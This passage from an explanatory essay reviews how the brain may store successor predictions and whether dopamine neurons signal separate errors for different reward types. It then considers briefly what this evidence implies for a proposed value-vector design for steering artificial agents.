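Planning and re-weighting predict different behavior when the route to a reward changes but the reward does not. Suppose a person learns that door 1 leads through a green hall to a room with 10 coins, while door 2 leads through a yellow hall to a room with 1 coin. If they rely on stored successor predictions, they remember which room each door eventually leads to and multiply that prediction by the room's value.

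If the person now learns that the rooms have swapped contents, only the weights need to change. The prediction for door 1 is still correct, but the door's value falls from 10 to 1, so the person chooses door 2. If instead the rooms keep their contents and the halls swap exits, the person learns this by starting in the halls, without going through either door. The predictions for the halls change, but the prediction for door 1 still includes the room with 10 coins, so the person wrongly chooses door 1.

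Someone who plans the whole route would choose correctly in both cases, while someone who had stored only a total value for each door would choose wrongly in both. Someone who had stored successor predictions should adapt quickly to changed rewards but slowly to changed transitions, meaning changes in which situation follows which.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. This supports the idea that people store predictions they can re-weight. Because the difference is one of degree, it's also compatible with a mixture of stored predictions and planning. The finding doesn't show that people store a separate total for each type of reward, since successor predictions can be of future places or events, whatever rewards they contain.

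The distinction affects how much an animal has to store. In the room of 36 squares, a full table of successor predictions contained 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for reward bases. The larger table can be used to compute values for any new reward that depends on the square, while reward bases allow this only for new weights on the three object types.

### One dopamine signal or many

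According to the standard theory, dopamine neurons all signal the same temporal-difference error, which trains value estimates in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia. A brain with a value vector would need a separate error for each type of reward. Millidge and colleagues looked for such errors in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, the only published data they knew of on how individual dopamine neurons respond to cues for distinct types of reward.

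In one experiment, a monkey saw one of five pictures, each of which predicted a particular amount of juice or banana. Its earlier choices showed that it liked the largest amounts of juice and banana best. If every neuron signalled the same error, neurons that responded strongly to the picture for one of these two rewards should also have responded strongly to the picture for the other. But the two responses were almost uncorrelated. One neuron's firing rate rose with the predicted amount of juice but fell below its resting level for the largest amount of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward.

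In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value on firing depended significantly on the type of reward. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced seven or more. All the neurons also responded to overall value to some extent, and most seemed to encode a mixture of the juice and banana errors. Millidge and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. It is good evidence that this monkey's neurons differed, but data from one animal can't show how common the pattern is.

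In simulation, mixed error signals can still train separate value estimates. Millidge and colleagues built a network in which each dopamine neuron received a random mixture of errors and had random connections to the striatum, and the network learned the correct values for juice and banana. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023) similarly shows that a broad, unspecific dopamine projection could in principle carry a usable vector of errors. It is not yet known whether the striatum uses such a vector. The evidence for separate signals is stronger in fruit flies, where particular dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water or courtship and connect mainly within their own zone.

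Dopamine neurons can also differ for reasons unrelated to the type of reward. In a complex environment, they respond to different features of the situation but behave more alike when the reward arrives. The feature-specific prediction error model explains this by assuming that each neuron calculates its error from only some of the features the brain uses to predict reward. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that fit this model, though they might instead come from another visual area of the brain. As Millidge and colleagues point out, the model's errors together train a single value function, so although they form a vector, all of its entries concern the same total reward.

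If an animal expects apple juice and gets equally good orange juice, it has predicted the value correctly but made a sensory prediction error about the flavour. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) studied such errors in rats and people in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, and concluded that groups of dopamine neurons signal what the error was about. This signal carries more information than a single reward error, but predicting a flavour is not the same as predicting how much of each needed reward will follow.

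Other codes describe the size or timing of reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, neurons predict different percentiles of the same reward. If a cue brings anywhere from 0 to 10 drops of juice, a pessimistic group of neurons might predict 2 and an optimistic group 8, so 5 drops would be more than the first group predicted and less than the second predicted. Neurons with different discount rates would carry information about timing. With a rate of 0.9, one drop on the third step and 0.81 of a drop on the first step are both worth 0.81. With a rate of 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.25 and the earlier one is still worth 0.81.

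| What differs between neurons | What their predictions describe together | Can new weights cancel one type of reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of reward | How much food, water or salt to expect | Yes |
| Features of the situation | What the prediction of total reward is based on | No |
| Percentile | The range of possible total rewards | No |
| Discount rate | When the total reward will arrive | No |

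Only the first of these would give the brain the kind of vector Byrnes proposed, so finding that dopamine neurons differ from one another is not enough to support his claim.

### From animals to artificial agents

Small artificial agents such as SAC-D had already shown that a value vector is feasible. The biological evidence could also show that a value vector is compatible with general intelligence, but so far it concerns only a few basic needs. A rat can taste salt, so every mouthful provides a reliable signal for training the prediction. Many of Byrnes's reward components would lack such a signal. For example, an AGI would have no comparable sense organ for detecting whether an action violates human norms.

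The mixed signals in the monkey's brain also provide no precedent for reading an agent's reasons from its value estimates, because a brain can use a mixture without labelling its parts. A designer can assign each output of an artificial critic to a named component, but recordings from animals can't show whether those outputs remain accurate in a more capable agent.

The injections in the salt experiment come closest to Byrnes's steering wheel, because experimenters changed the rats' needs and the rats' behaviour changed at once. But the rats could neither foresee the injections nor understand what the injections would do to their preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that could do both would respond.
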